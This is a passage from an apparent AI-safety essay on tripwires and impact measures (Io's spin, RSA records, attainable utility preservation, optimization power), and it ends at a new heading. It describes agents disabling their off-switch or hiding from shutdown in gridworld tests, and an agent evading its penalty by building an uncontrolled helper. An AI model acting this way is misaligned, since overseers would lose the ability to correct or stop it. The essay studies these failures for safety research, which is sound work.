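A spinning body has rotational energy ½Iω², where ω is its rate of rotation and I is its moment of inertia, which measures how strongly it resists a change in spin. *Planetary Satellite Physical Parameters*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists a mean radius of 1,821.5 kilometres for Io. It also lists Io's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant as 5,959.915 km³/s², which gives a mass of 8.93 × 10²² kilograms.

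The moment of inertia also depends on how the mass is distributed. It would be 0.4MR² for a uniform ball, where M is the mass and R the radius. For Io the factor is about 0.378, because the moon is denser towards its centre, so I is about 1.12 × 10³⁵ kg m². One turn every 42.46 hours makes ω about 4.11 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second. The rotational energy is therefore

½ × 1.12 × 10³⁵ × (4.11 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁵ joules

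Small errors in these inputs barely change the answer. Treating Io as a uniform ball would raise it by 6%, and using a slightly larger published radius of 1,824 kilometres would raise it by 0.3%.

Rotational energy grows with the square of the spin rate, so a 1% faster spin requires about 2% more energy, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). The change would therefore take all of humanity's energy supply, at the 2025 level, for about 3,200 years. Smaller changes would require far less energy.

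| Increase in Io's rate of spin (illustration) | Energy added to the spin | Time at the world's 2025 energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ J | Under 3 hours |
| One part in a million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ J | About 4 months |
| 1% | 1.9 × 10²⁴ J | About 3,200 years |
| 13% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ J | About 44,000 years |

The difficulty of changing Io's spin therefore depends on the size of the change. Only a system with thousands of times humanity's annual energy supply, or thousands of years to work in, could trigger a tripwire set at 1%. A system with much less energy or time could trigger one set at one part in a billion, if astronomers had instruments good enough to detect the change.

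The table counts only the energy that ends up in the spin, and any real method would waste some. A machine on Io's equator could, for example, throw rock westwards at the moon's escape velocity, about 2.6 kilometres per second, since slower rock would fall back and cancel the effect. To speed up the spin by 1%, the machine would have to throw about 10¹⁹ kilograms. That would take around 3 × 10²⁵ joules, or 17 times the figure in the table, because most of the energy would leave with the rock.

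Jupiter makes a lasting change to Io's spin even harder. Io keeps the same face towards the planet and is slightly elongated in that direction. When the long axis swings out of line, Jupiter's gravity pulls it back. A rough calculation from the lengths of Io's axes suggests that a push that suddenly changed the spin rate by 1% would leave the average rate the same. Io would instead rock about 4° to either side, about once every 13 days. It would turn freely only if the push changed the spin rate by about 13%, which is why the table includes that case. Astronomers who watched only the average rate could therefore miss a very large push.

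Energy is also an incomplete measure because having energy doesn't guarantee being able to direct it. Sunlight delivers 1.9 × 10²⁴ joules to Io roughly every 115 years but barely affects its spin, since nearly all of that energy becomes heat. And for many quantities, joules don't meaningfully measure how hard they are to change. For example, a false rumour can move a share price but takes hardly any energy to spread.

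### Control energy

Control engineers have a measure that applies to steering in general. It assumes that a system changes in steps, according to a linear rule:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x is a list of the system's variables and u is a list of the pushes someone applies. The matrix A describes how the system develops by itself, and B describes how strongly each push acts on each variable. If the system starts at zero, the least effort that brings it to a target x_f after T steps is

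E = x_fᵀ W⁻¹ x_f

where W, the controllability Gramian, is the sum of AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ for k from 0 to T − 1. It adds up how strongly the pushes at each step still affect the final state. Engineers call E the minimum control energy, but it is the sum of the squares of the pushes and need not be in joules.

With a single variable, the matrices become ordinary numbers a and b, and W is b²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), with one term for each step. In the table below, b and the target are both 1. The last column shows what happens if the controller is wrong about the starting value by 0.01.

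| Behaviour of the variable (illustration) | Effort with 1 push | Effort with 10 pushes | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts back towards zero (a = 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.00001 |
| Stays where it is put (a = 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Runs away from zero (a = 2) | 1 | 0.000003 | 10.24 |

The variable in the top row behaves like a room that cools down after each burst of heating. Early pushes fade, so extra time saves little effort. In the middle row nothing fades, and ten pushes of 0.1 reach the target with a tenth of the effort of one big push. The bottom row resembles the weather, where the system amplifies an early push so much that steering takes almost no force. It also amplifies mistakes, so an initial error of 0.01 grows to ten times the size of the target.

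The formula assumes that the controller knows the starting state and the rule exactly. Steering the weather would mainly take knowledge, while changing Io's spin would mainly take energy and machinery, so a system whose only advantage was better forecasting might gain control of some storms long before it could change Io's spin.

The effort in the formula also depends on the strength of the connection, b, and halving b quadruples it. As b approaches zero, the effort grows without limit, and at zero no push has any effect. The formula is of limited use because it requires A and B, which nobody has for the world as a whole. Most real systems also aren't linear, so engineers usually trust such a calculation only for small changes around a known state.

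### Empowerment

Empowerment, a measure from research on artificial agents, is the largest amount of information that an agent can send to a variable through its choice of actions. If an agent can reliably set a dial to any of eight positions, its empowerment over the dial is three bits, because eight positions can encode three yes-or-no answers. Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's action and the variable's later state, over all probability distributions over actions.

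Empowerment separates steering from disturbing quite well. Suppose a coin lies heads up. An agent that can place it either way up has one bit of empowerment over it. An agent that can only leave it alone or toss it has about 0.32 bits, because tails would show that it had tossed the coin but heads would leave some doubt. If someone else has already given the coin a fair toss, an agent that can only toss it again or leave it alone has none. Its toss may well change which side lands up, but the result would reveal nothing about whether it had tossed the coin. People are in roughly the same position with next year's hurricanes.

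Empowerment doesn't account for the resources an action requires or the importance of its effects. A dial with eight positions provides three bits of empowerment whether it controls a desk lamp or a dam. The result also depends on how finely the instruments measure the variable and which actions the analyst thought to include. If an AI had discovered a way to act on Io that the analyst left out, it would have more empowerment than the analyst calculated.

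A further problem is that almost all hard-to-influence quantities have zero empowerment. People today can't send a readable message through the spin of Io or the spin of a planet in another galaxy, so empowerment shows that both are out of reach but can't be used to rank them. The energy needed to change them can, at least when the obstacle is mass.

### Light that left a star long ago

The quantity that is hardest to influence isn't necessarily the best tripwire, because a quantity that nothing can influence can't reveal even a very powerful system.

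Armstrong and Levinstein observe that an action has repercussions throughout its future light cone, which contains every place and time that a signal from the action could reach at or below the speed of light. The light that reaches a telescope tonight from a star a thousand light years away left the star about a thousand years ago, before anyone built a computer. The star as it was then lies outside the future light cone of anything an AI does now. If the star's recorded position is wrong, the cause must be something in nature, a mistake in the model of the star's motion, or a fault in the instruments.

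An AI could still affect the light near the end of its journey. If the system has been running for a year, the earliest signals it sent outwards met tonight's starlight half a light year from Earth, so it could have affected the light only within that distance. It could in principle have put something in the light's path, though tampering with the telescope would be much easier, and neither would change where the star was when the light left it.

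A displacement of the star itself is thus equally probable whether or not a dangerous system exists, so observing one would be no evidence either way. Control energy and empowerment lead to the same conclusion in this case. The push has no effect on the variable, so b is zero, the control energy is infinite and the empowerment is zero.

A useful tripwire needs a quantity that people can't influence but the systems they fear could. Jupiter's moon Io may provide one, since impacts, gravity and machinery can all act on it. Starlight is out of reach even for those systems, but it could help in checking the equipment. If the same telescope recorded a shift in Io and matching shifts in a hundred unrelated stars, astronomers would suspect a fault in the telescope.

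### The historical record and how quickly it dates

The remaining way to measure difficulty is to look at how far people have ever moved the quantity, which requires no theory of how they could influence it. People have never changed Io's spin. Such a record can end suddenly, though. Until 2022, people had never measurably changed the orbit of any natural body. That year, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its nearly twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. Io is roughly twenty trillion times as heavy as Dimorphos, so this is little evidence of how hard Io's spin is to change.

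A record can stand because a task is nearly impossible, or because few people have tried hard. One well-documented record in cryptography is the size of the largest RSA challenge number that anyone has publicly factored. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied together to make a key. Researchers measure that difficulty by trying to factor a published list of challenge numbers. People can influence the record, but not the factors themselves, which are fixed by arithmetic.

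In February 2020 that record reached 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* reports that the team that set it used free software called CADO-NFS. The record stood for more than six years, until Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, as Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number. Weis (2026) gives the two factors in *RSA-896* and credits Anthropic's AI model Claude with a share in the work.

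Both results came from adapting existing software rather than from a mathematical breakthrough. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech site Root.cz, Lu used the general number field sieve, a long-established method, and an optimized version of CADO-NFS. AI coding agents called Devin helped to move the heavy parts of the calculation to graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organize the runs. The work used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $414,000. Lu estimates that the changes made the most expensive stage, the sieving, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude in a similar way to adapt existing software, and needed ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

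In August 2026, the historical record gave good reason to think that factoring an 896-bit number would be difficult. The number is only 8% longer than the 2020 record, but the standard formula for the sieve implies that factoring it takes about seven times as much work. Ordinary engineering, much of it by AI agents, closed that gap in less than three weeks. A tripwire set at 896 bits would have gone off in September because of cheaper computing and better software.

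Larger RSA keys are still much harder to break than the 896-bit number in the new record. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, and a 2048-bit number, the usual size today, about 35 billion times as much. These ratios are rough because the formula behind them leaves out memory limits and other practical obstacles. On 1 December 2026 the site still listed 2048-bit keys as unbroken. However, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents and a group of cryptographers found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1024-bit keys.

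Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, told UC San Diego that researchers need to keep setting such records to update the recommended key sizes. Anyone who kept a list of hard-to-influence quantities would similarly have to test regularly how far people could move each one with the latest tools, and remove those that had become easy to influence.

A quantity that is hard to influence because it involves a large mass should stay hard to influence for longer. The Energy Institute reports that world energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, a single year's supply would take about 480 years to match the energy needed to speed up Io's spin by 1%, and people would see the change coming. An AI system that built its own power stations and factories might increase its energy supply faster. If its supply started at the world's present level and doubled every year, it would reach the same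 point in under twelve years.

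## Weighting by difficulty, by human value or by ability

Anyone who measures changes across a list of variables has to decide how much each change counts. Weighting by difficulty counts a change more heavily the harder the variable is to change. Speeding up Io's spin by 1% would count heavily because it would take an enormous amount of energy, even though hardly anyone on Earth would be better or worse off. Weighting by human value counts a change more heavily the more people care about it, so a new disease that could kill millions of people would count heavily even if causing it took little energy. Some researchers have dropped lists of variables and instead measure how much an action changes what somebody is able to achieve.

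### Reasons to leave values out

In the Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky argues that deciding which variables matter requires going into human values in detail. Designers who tried to teach an AI every bad effect would have to teach it much of human ethics, and a single omission could be disastrous. A list of forbidden effects may work while the AI can do only what its designers have thought of, then fail once it gains a new ability. For example, people who had never heard of self-replicating nanomachines would not have put them on the list. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could more easily learn to disturb as little as possible in general.

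The AI researcher Alexander Turner makes the related point in *Reframing Impact* that a safeguard is meant to catch failures of the main plan. If that plan is to teach an AI human values, a safeguard that relies on the same lessons will fail when the plan does.

Difficulty weights avoid this problem because people can estimate them without settling ethical questions. Two people with opposite moral views would calculate the same energy for speeding up Io. They might disagree about whether energy, money or the historical record best measures difficulty, but they would not have to agree on ethics to settle that.

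People with opposite values can also agree about how big a change is. Naiff and Goel suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a high-impact event, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. They add that overestimates do fairly little harm, because an AI that overestimates the impact of its actions merely does less than it could. Designers can therefore use the highest estimate that anyone gives. These points support having an AI learn about impact from people rather than ignoring people entirely. Overestimates also do more harm in an alarm, where each one may start an inquiry.

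### Air molecules and poison gas

Victoria Krakovna, who also works on impact measures, objects that a value-neutral measure will mostly track things people don't care about, such as waste heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. Designers could prevent the AI from perceiving single molecules, but it might then also miss a poisonous gas in the room. Krakovna suspects that no measure can be both useful and completely value-neutral.

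But Krakovna doesn't think neutrality is essential. A measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of human values. One existing method infers some of what people value without asking them anything, by examining the agent's surroundings when it starts. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people must have taken care not to knock them over, so the agent should take care too.

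Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, doubts that this leaves much for an impact measure to do. A measure could ignore butterfly effects only if it described the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge it. Finding those terms would probably take as much human input as teaching the AI values, so designers might as well do that instead. Filan called this more of an impression than a belief.

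The commenter Vaniver came to a similar view by studying relative reachability, a measure that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The measure gives sensible results only if the description of those states already reflects what people value. Vaniver thought this dependence might be useful, because people could train an AI by telling it how different two situations are instead of which one is better.

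Rohin Shah thought in 2019 that no impact measure was likely to meet three goals at once: to be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values; to be safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe; and to leave the AI able to do useful work. Shah also thought that researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and said little about usefulness.

These objections are very strong against difficulty weights in a penalty. Most people don't care about Io's spin, for example, and a penalty that weighted it heavily could lead an AI to let people die rather than disturb the moon. Astronomers who watch Io as an outside alarm don't have to choose between its spin and anyone's life.

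Difficulty weights would also stop Krakovna's air molecules from setting off an alarm, provided that designers measured how hard the molecules are to disturb rather than how hard they are to steer. A person disturbs air molecules just by breathing, though nobody can steer a particular one across a room.

By Shah's criteria, an alarm on hard-to-influence quantities is objective and lets ordinary work continue, since that work rarely changes them. It fails Shah's safety criterion because it misses every catastrophe that doesn't change those quantities.

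### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines impact without a list of variables. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present position. An action has a large impact if it greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs the floor to be clean, and breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs its products.

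The designers can pick a set of auxiliary goals, even at random, without knowing the correct goal. The agent then tries to keep its ability to achieve all of them roughly constant. If abilities tend to rise and fall together, this will usually protect the agent's ability to achieve the correct goal too, so the designers can correct their mistakes later.

For an action a in a situation s, the penalty is

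Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the assigned job and λ sets how heavily impact counts. Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is a fraction of what the agent could achieve if it did nothing.

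Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a room and has three auxiliary goals: keeping a vase whole, standing at the window and moving a crate. In the table, each way of crossing is a single action, and λ is 0.67, the 2019 paper's default.

| Action (illustration) | Vase | Window | Crate | Penalty / Scale | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
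| Walk around the vase | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Take every battery in the building, then cross | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The robot walks around the vase. Taking the batteries breaks nothing and improves the robot's prospects for all three goals, but the penalty is almost as large as for smashing the vase because it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides from people who want to switch it off can achieve more than one that has been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

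### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with episodes of at most 20 steps. In three of them, an ordinary agent did damage by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumping into a person, or disabling its off-switch. The other two tested for bad behavior that a penalty itself might cause. An agent could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break, or block a pallet on its way to a worker.

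AUP avoided all five side effects, but several variants failed. One variant compared the world with one in which it had never acted, and it put the vase back. Another compared the world with its starting state and blocked the pallet. A third counted only losses of ability and disabled the off-switch.

A simpler version without a model of the future also disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it. This choice changes its ability to achieve the single goal of staying on by 1 point, while the true difference between staying on and being off is 250 points. The full version avoided the mistake by simulating several steps of doing nothing.

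Random goals worked surprisingly well in these tests. The agents used 30 by default, but five were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that in such small worlds, an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually does the same to many others.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of puzzles with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Agents earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and a hidden score recorded how badly they disturbed fragile green ones. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, the output of a neural network that had learnt to compress the agent's view into a single number.

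The researchers compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with one that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a static world | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells in a static world | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
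| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The penalty on changed cells is a small example of a list of variables, with an equal weight for each cell. It protected the green cells well in the static worlds, though it had an advantage because the hidden score also measured changes to cells. Where cells appeared by themselves, it penalized the agent for changes the agent hadn't made, and the agent wandered aimlessly. Part of that failure comes from using the starting state as the baseline, so the experiment isn't a clean comparison between measuring ability and measuring variables.

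AUP also needed careful tuning. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. The results with four and eight auxiliary goals surprised the researchers, because adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

### What has followed since 2020

Later researchers have built parts of AUP into larger designs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends it to an agent that can't see the full state of the world. The agent compares how well it expects to be able to achieve each auxiliary goal, given its beliefs before and after an action. Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and above doing the assigned job. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these objectives accurately enough and plans well enough, the probability of a safety violation stays below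 a calculable limit.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original method requires an estimate of the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action.

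Their system also adjusts λ as it runs:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the users will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5% and each violation counts as 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe step lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games, the method reduced ethical violations while the agent kept its reward. In both tests, the violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

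But this version is no longer neutral about values, because somebody has to choose the overseers and decide what counts as harm. So Filan's doubt seems to hold for the most practical successor to AUP.

Everyday safeguards for AI agents rely even more openly on human judgement. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. Another system blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These measures are similar to the lists of forbidden changes that Yudkowsky criticized, although reversibility is a fairly neutral criterion and is related to preserving options.

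Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure ability directly in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They estimate a form of empowerment from records of an agent's actions and observations, without using scores for reaching goals. In small games where they could calculate true empowerment, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with it. Agents with more empowerment also did better on average at tasks in text games, on websites and with software tools. The method can reveal ability without a list of valuable or difficult variables, but only in an environment where someone has recorded what the agent does.

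Another weakness of AUP is that it measures the agent's own abilities and assumes that people's abilities will change in a similar way. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options AUP protects belong to the agent. A machine that doesn't breathe might therefore lose few options by poisoning the air.

Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole that Armstrong found. An agent can build a helper that it doesn't control, and the helper's abilities don't count towards the agent's own. Restrictions on creating the helper are easy to satisfy. A list of variables in the world avoids this loophole, because Io's spin would change whether the agent or the helper pushed it.

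### Are the hardest quantities the least valued?

If people cared least about whatever was hardest to change, difficulty weights would rank quantities in the opposite order to value weights. *Half-baked idea*, a 2025 forum proposal by the pseudonymous writer Q Home, comes close to implying this. It begins with ordinary activities such as walking, moving objects and staying in one place. Q Home calls the measurable features of these activities, such as speed and continuity of movement, "fundamental variables". According to Q Home, people by default care only about things they can control through such activities. A person can control the distance to the bed by walking towards it, but probably can't control the distance between two particular oxygen molecules.

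A later post by the same writer, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, broadens the claim to whatever people could easily influence or understand. The writer argues that people could not have formed values about things they had no way to affect or understand, and that new values grow out of old ones. By this reasoning, people care most about a diamond or its appearance, less about its individual atoms, and least about the quantum links between those atoms and other objects.

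Q Home also applies the idea to impact. An AI told to make cars pink may use paint, but it should not arrange water droplets in the air to make the cars look pink, because using variables that people can't easily control or understand is undesirable by default. Difficulty would then have some moral significance, since it would mark methods that people wouldn't normally want.

The commenter TsviBT objected that people value friendship partly because another mind can always surprise them. Q Home replied that people can care about some understandable features of a thing they don't fully understand. For example, someone may want a random-number generator to keep working without caring which number comes next. Another critic worried that if the AI decides when to go beyond the fundamental variables, designers face the original alignment problem again. Q Home agreed that an impact measure would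 need a principled way to tell when going beyond them was acceptable.

The proposal doesn't show that the quantities hardest to influence are the ones people value least. Nobody can change the Sun's output, for example, but every harvest depends on it. *Half-baked idea* allows for this, because it sets aside only obscure variables with no significant effect on things people can control, which includes Io's spin but not sunlight. The later post also concedes that small events outside human understanding might add up to a catastrophe, so people would still need to predict them.

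Naiff and Goel similarly argue that people would count the Moon's disappearance as a high-impact event even if they cared nothing for the Moon itself, because it would affect things they do care about. Difficulty and value are therefore separate properties, although some things, such as the Sun's output, are both nearly impossible to change and indispensable, and others, such as a pebble's position, are neither.

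### A pandemic and a moon

The two weightings can rank the same events in opposite orders. Suppose someone releases an engineered pathogen that kills 20 million people and leaves world GDP 5% below its forecast. Separately, a space programme uses solar-powered machines on Io to speed up that moon's spin by one part in a million, which harms nobody and raises world GDP by 0.1%. The weights below are assumptions, and each total is the weighted sum of the changes.

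| Variable (illustration) | Change in the pandemic | Change in the space project | Difficulty weight | Value weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Io's spin, in parts per million | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| World GDP, in per cent | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths from a new pathogen, in millions | 20 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total by difficulty** | **25** | **1,000.1** | | |
| **Total by value** | **205** | **0.1** | | |

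Weighting by difficulty gives the space project a score 40 times as high as the pandemic's, while weighting by value gives the pandemic a score about 2,000 times as high as the space project's. The difficulty weighting used here gives Io a weight of 1,000, but any weight above about 25 would still put the space project first. The ranking would reverse if designers compressed the scale until Io counted only ten times as much as GDP.

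The value total is also flawed because it counts a 5% rise in GDP as heavily as a 5% fall. To tell good changes from bad ones, designers would have to give each change a plus or minus sign, which would mean specifying human values directly.

How an ability measure ranks outcomes depends on whose ability it counts. Machines that can speed up a moon could do many other things, so the space project would score highly even before they acted on Io. The pandemic would sharply reduce what people can achieve, but an AI that didn't depend on people might lose almost none of its own options. AUP as Turner and colleagues defined it could therefore give that AI only a small penalty for causing the pandemic.

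Harmless space engineering has already set a record of this kind. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft shortened the orbit of the small moon Dimorphos around its companion asteroid. In March 2026, NASA reported that DART had also changed the pair's 770-day solar orbit by a fraction of a second, the first time a human-made object had measurably altered a celestial body's path around the Sun. According to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun*, neither asteroid posed a danger to Earth.

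The spacecraft weighed 570 kilograms and was travelling at about 22,530 kilometres an hour, so its kinetic energy was only about 3,100 kilowatt-hours. The change would have counted as extraordinary under a difficulty weight based on the historical record, but as minor under one based on that energy. Under a value weight, it would have counted for almost nothing, or as a benefit, since the mission tested a way to protect the Earth.

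Difficulty weights are therefore suited to an outside alarm for detecting extraordinary power, including power that has harmed nobody. Developers should not use them to decide what an AI may sacrifice to do its job. A penalty inside the AI and any system for detecting harm both need value weights, because the pandemic matters more than the moon. Ability measures are most useful during training or testing, when developers can observe an agent closely enough to estimate its options.

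Combining difficulty and value in one score would make the alarm unreliable. Multiplying the two weights would give Io's spin a weight of zero because it has no human value, and adding them would let an ordinary recession or epidemic set off an alarm meant to detect extraordinary power. Public health agencies should still track deaths, but on a separate list from the one that includes Io's spin.

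## When a surprising change is evidence of an optimizer

A change in Io's spin would be remarkable, but it wouldn't necessarily be the work of an agent. The usual measure of optimization power is based on how improbable an outcome would have been without an agent. To judge whether an agent caused the change, people watching Io also need to know how probable it would be if a powerful AI existed.

### Optimization power in bits

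Yudkowsky set out the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a way to weigh how common each outcome is when no agent interferes. Yudkowsky allows simple counting where the number of outcomes is finite. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, prefers to use the probability of each outcome by default, meaning if the agent doesn't act. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

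OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose someone posts a letter and wants it to arrive as early as possible. By default, the probability that it takes one day is 1/16, two days 3/16, three days 1/4, and longer 1/2. The sender makes a special arrangement, and the letter arrives in two days. The default probability of doing at least that well is 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4, so the sender has exerted two bits of optimization power.

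If the sender had wanted the letter to arrive late, any delivery time of two days or more would have been at least as good as the actual one. The default probability of such a time is 15/16, so the same delivery would amount to only 0.09 bits.

One commenter found it odd that bits from independent events add up. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores three bits for one use and six for two, though it is no more powerful the second time. The commenter suggested separating the optimization a system exerts on one occasion from its power, which would be the average over many occasions. A change in Io's spin would show what a system did on only one occasion, and the system might be able to do much more.

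### When nobody knows the preferences

Astronomers could estimate how likely Io's spin is to change by default, but they would have no preference ranking of outcomes to use in the formula. If an AI wanted Io to spin as fast as possible, the formula would include every increase at least as large as the observed one. If the AI wanted one exact speed, the formula would include only that speed. If it was mining the moon for metal, its ranking might not depend on the spin.

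An AI can therefore have a large effect and still get a tiny score. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to keep checking that nothing has tricked it. The formula gives this AI slightly less than one bit of optimization power, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

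Yudkowsky raised the opposite problem, in which an improbable result isn't evidence of a mind. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and it is hard to rule out that a mind wanted that very sequence. He answered that a theory about a mind has to shorten the description of what happened. Specifying a random-looking sequence as the mind's goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the tosses, so the total description is no shorter. A theory that a mind wanted Io to speed up by exactly 3.1724 parts in a million fails for the same reason. A series of changes that counted out the prime numbers would be much harder to dismiss.

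If the suspected mind's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer them and some to infer the mind's power. The remaining evidence must then fit those conclusions well enough to justify assuming a mind. One change in one moon leaves almost no evidence for that last step, so astronomers would have to look for more.

Trying every possible goal and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't work either. A commenter on Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) suggested this but immediately saw that everything would appear to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics, and to be succeeding perfectly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a similar problem with stones that supposedly crave cheese. One existing measure may avoid this problem because it gives a system no credit for pursuing a goal it can't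 affect, but the paper argues that altered versions of the example are still a problem.

A random shock can also be as improbable as a deliberate act. An asteroid big enough to change Io's spin might arrive less than once in a billion years. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one person proposed that asteroid strikes are dangerous because they increase entropy, or disorder, while powerful optimizers are dangerous because they reduce it. Another replied that an optimizer might be trying to increase entropy.

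Armstrong and Levinstein consider a related sign that doesn't depend on knowing the AI's goal. Without a powerful AI, probability is likely to be spread over many different futures, while an unconstrained AI may concentrate it on a few. They admit that an AI might thoroughly optimize the set of possible futures and still pass a statistical test for normal spread. Astronomers have a more basic problem, because they see only the one future that happens.

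### The default and the environment

Several commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the score depends too much on things outside the agent. One gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The formula gives both the same score if it uses one default for both places, but using a separate default for each requires somebody to first work out how likely a taco is in the desert. The commenter thought that finding the right default was the entire problem, since it amounts to knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

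Another commenter thought it strange that an agent should seem less of an optimizer to someone who understands it fully and so isn't surprised by what it does. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce that number, because the default describes the room without the robot. To avoid relying on a counterfactual, one could compare two equally messy rooms after putting the robot in only one.

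Nobody can run that experiment on Io, but Io's default is much easier to estimate than the taco's, because a moon's rotation follows well-understood physics and people barely affect it.

Armstrong questioned what the number means. A solution can be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear an AI for finding it. A commenter added that two tasks can require very different abilities even if a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both. One task might be to find the number that gives a certain total when added to another number. The other might be to find values that make a long logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A pocket calculator doing the first task would then get the same score as a machine doing the second, even though that machine could solve some of the hardest problems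 in computing.

Power can also come from something other than intelligence. A comment on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains far more optimization power than Einstein. This is a good objection to using optimization power to measure intelligence, but it matters little for a tripwire, because anyone able to change Io's spin would be dangerous however they acquired the means.

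Armstrong also suggested using measures of reduced impact in reverse, to detect large deviations from the status quo. This resembles a tripwire on Io and doesn't require knowing the AI's preferences, but it doesn't establish whether an agent caused the deviation.

### Steering in a causal network

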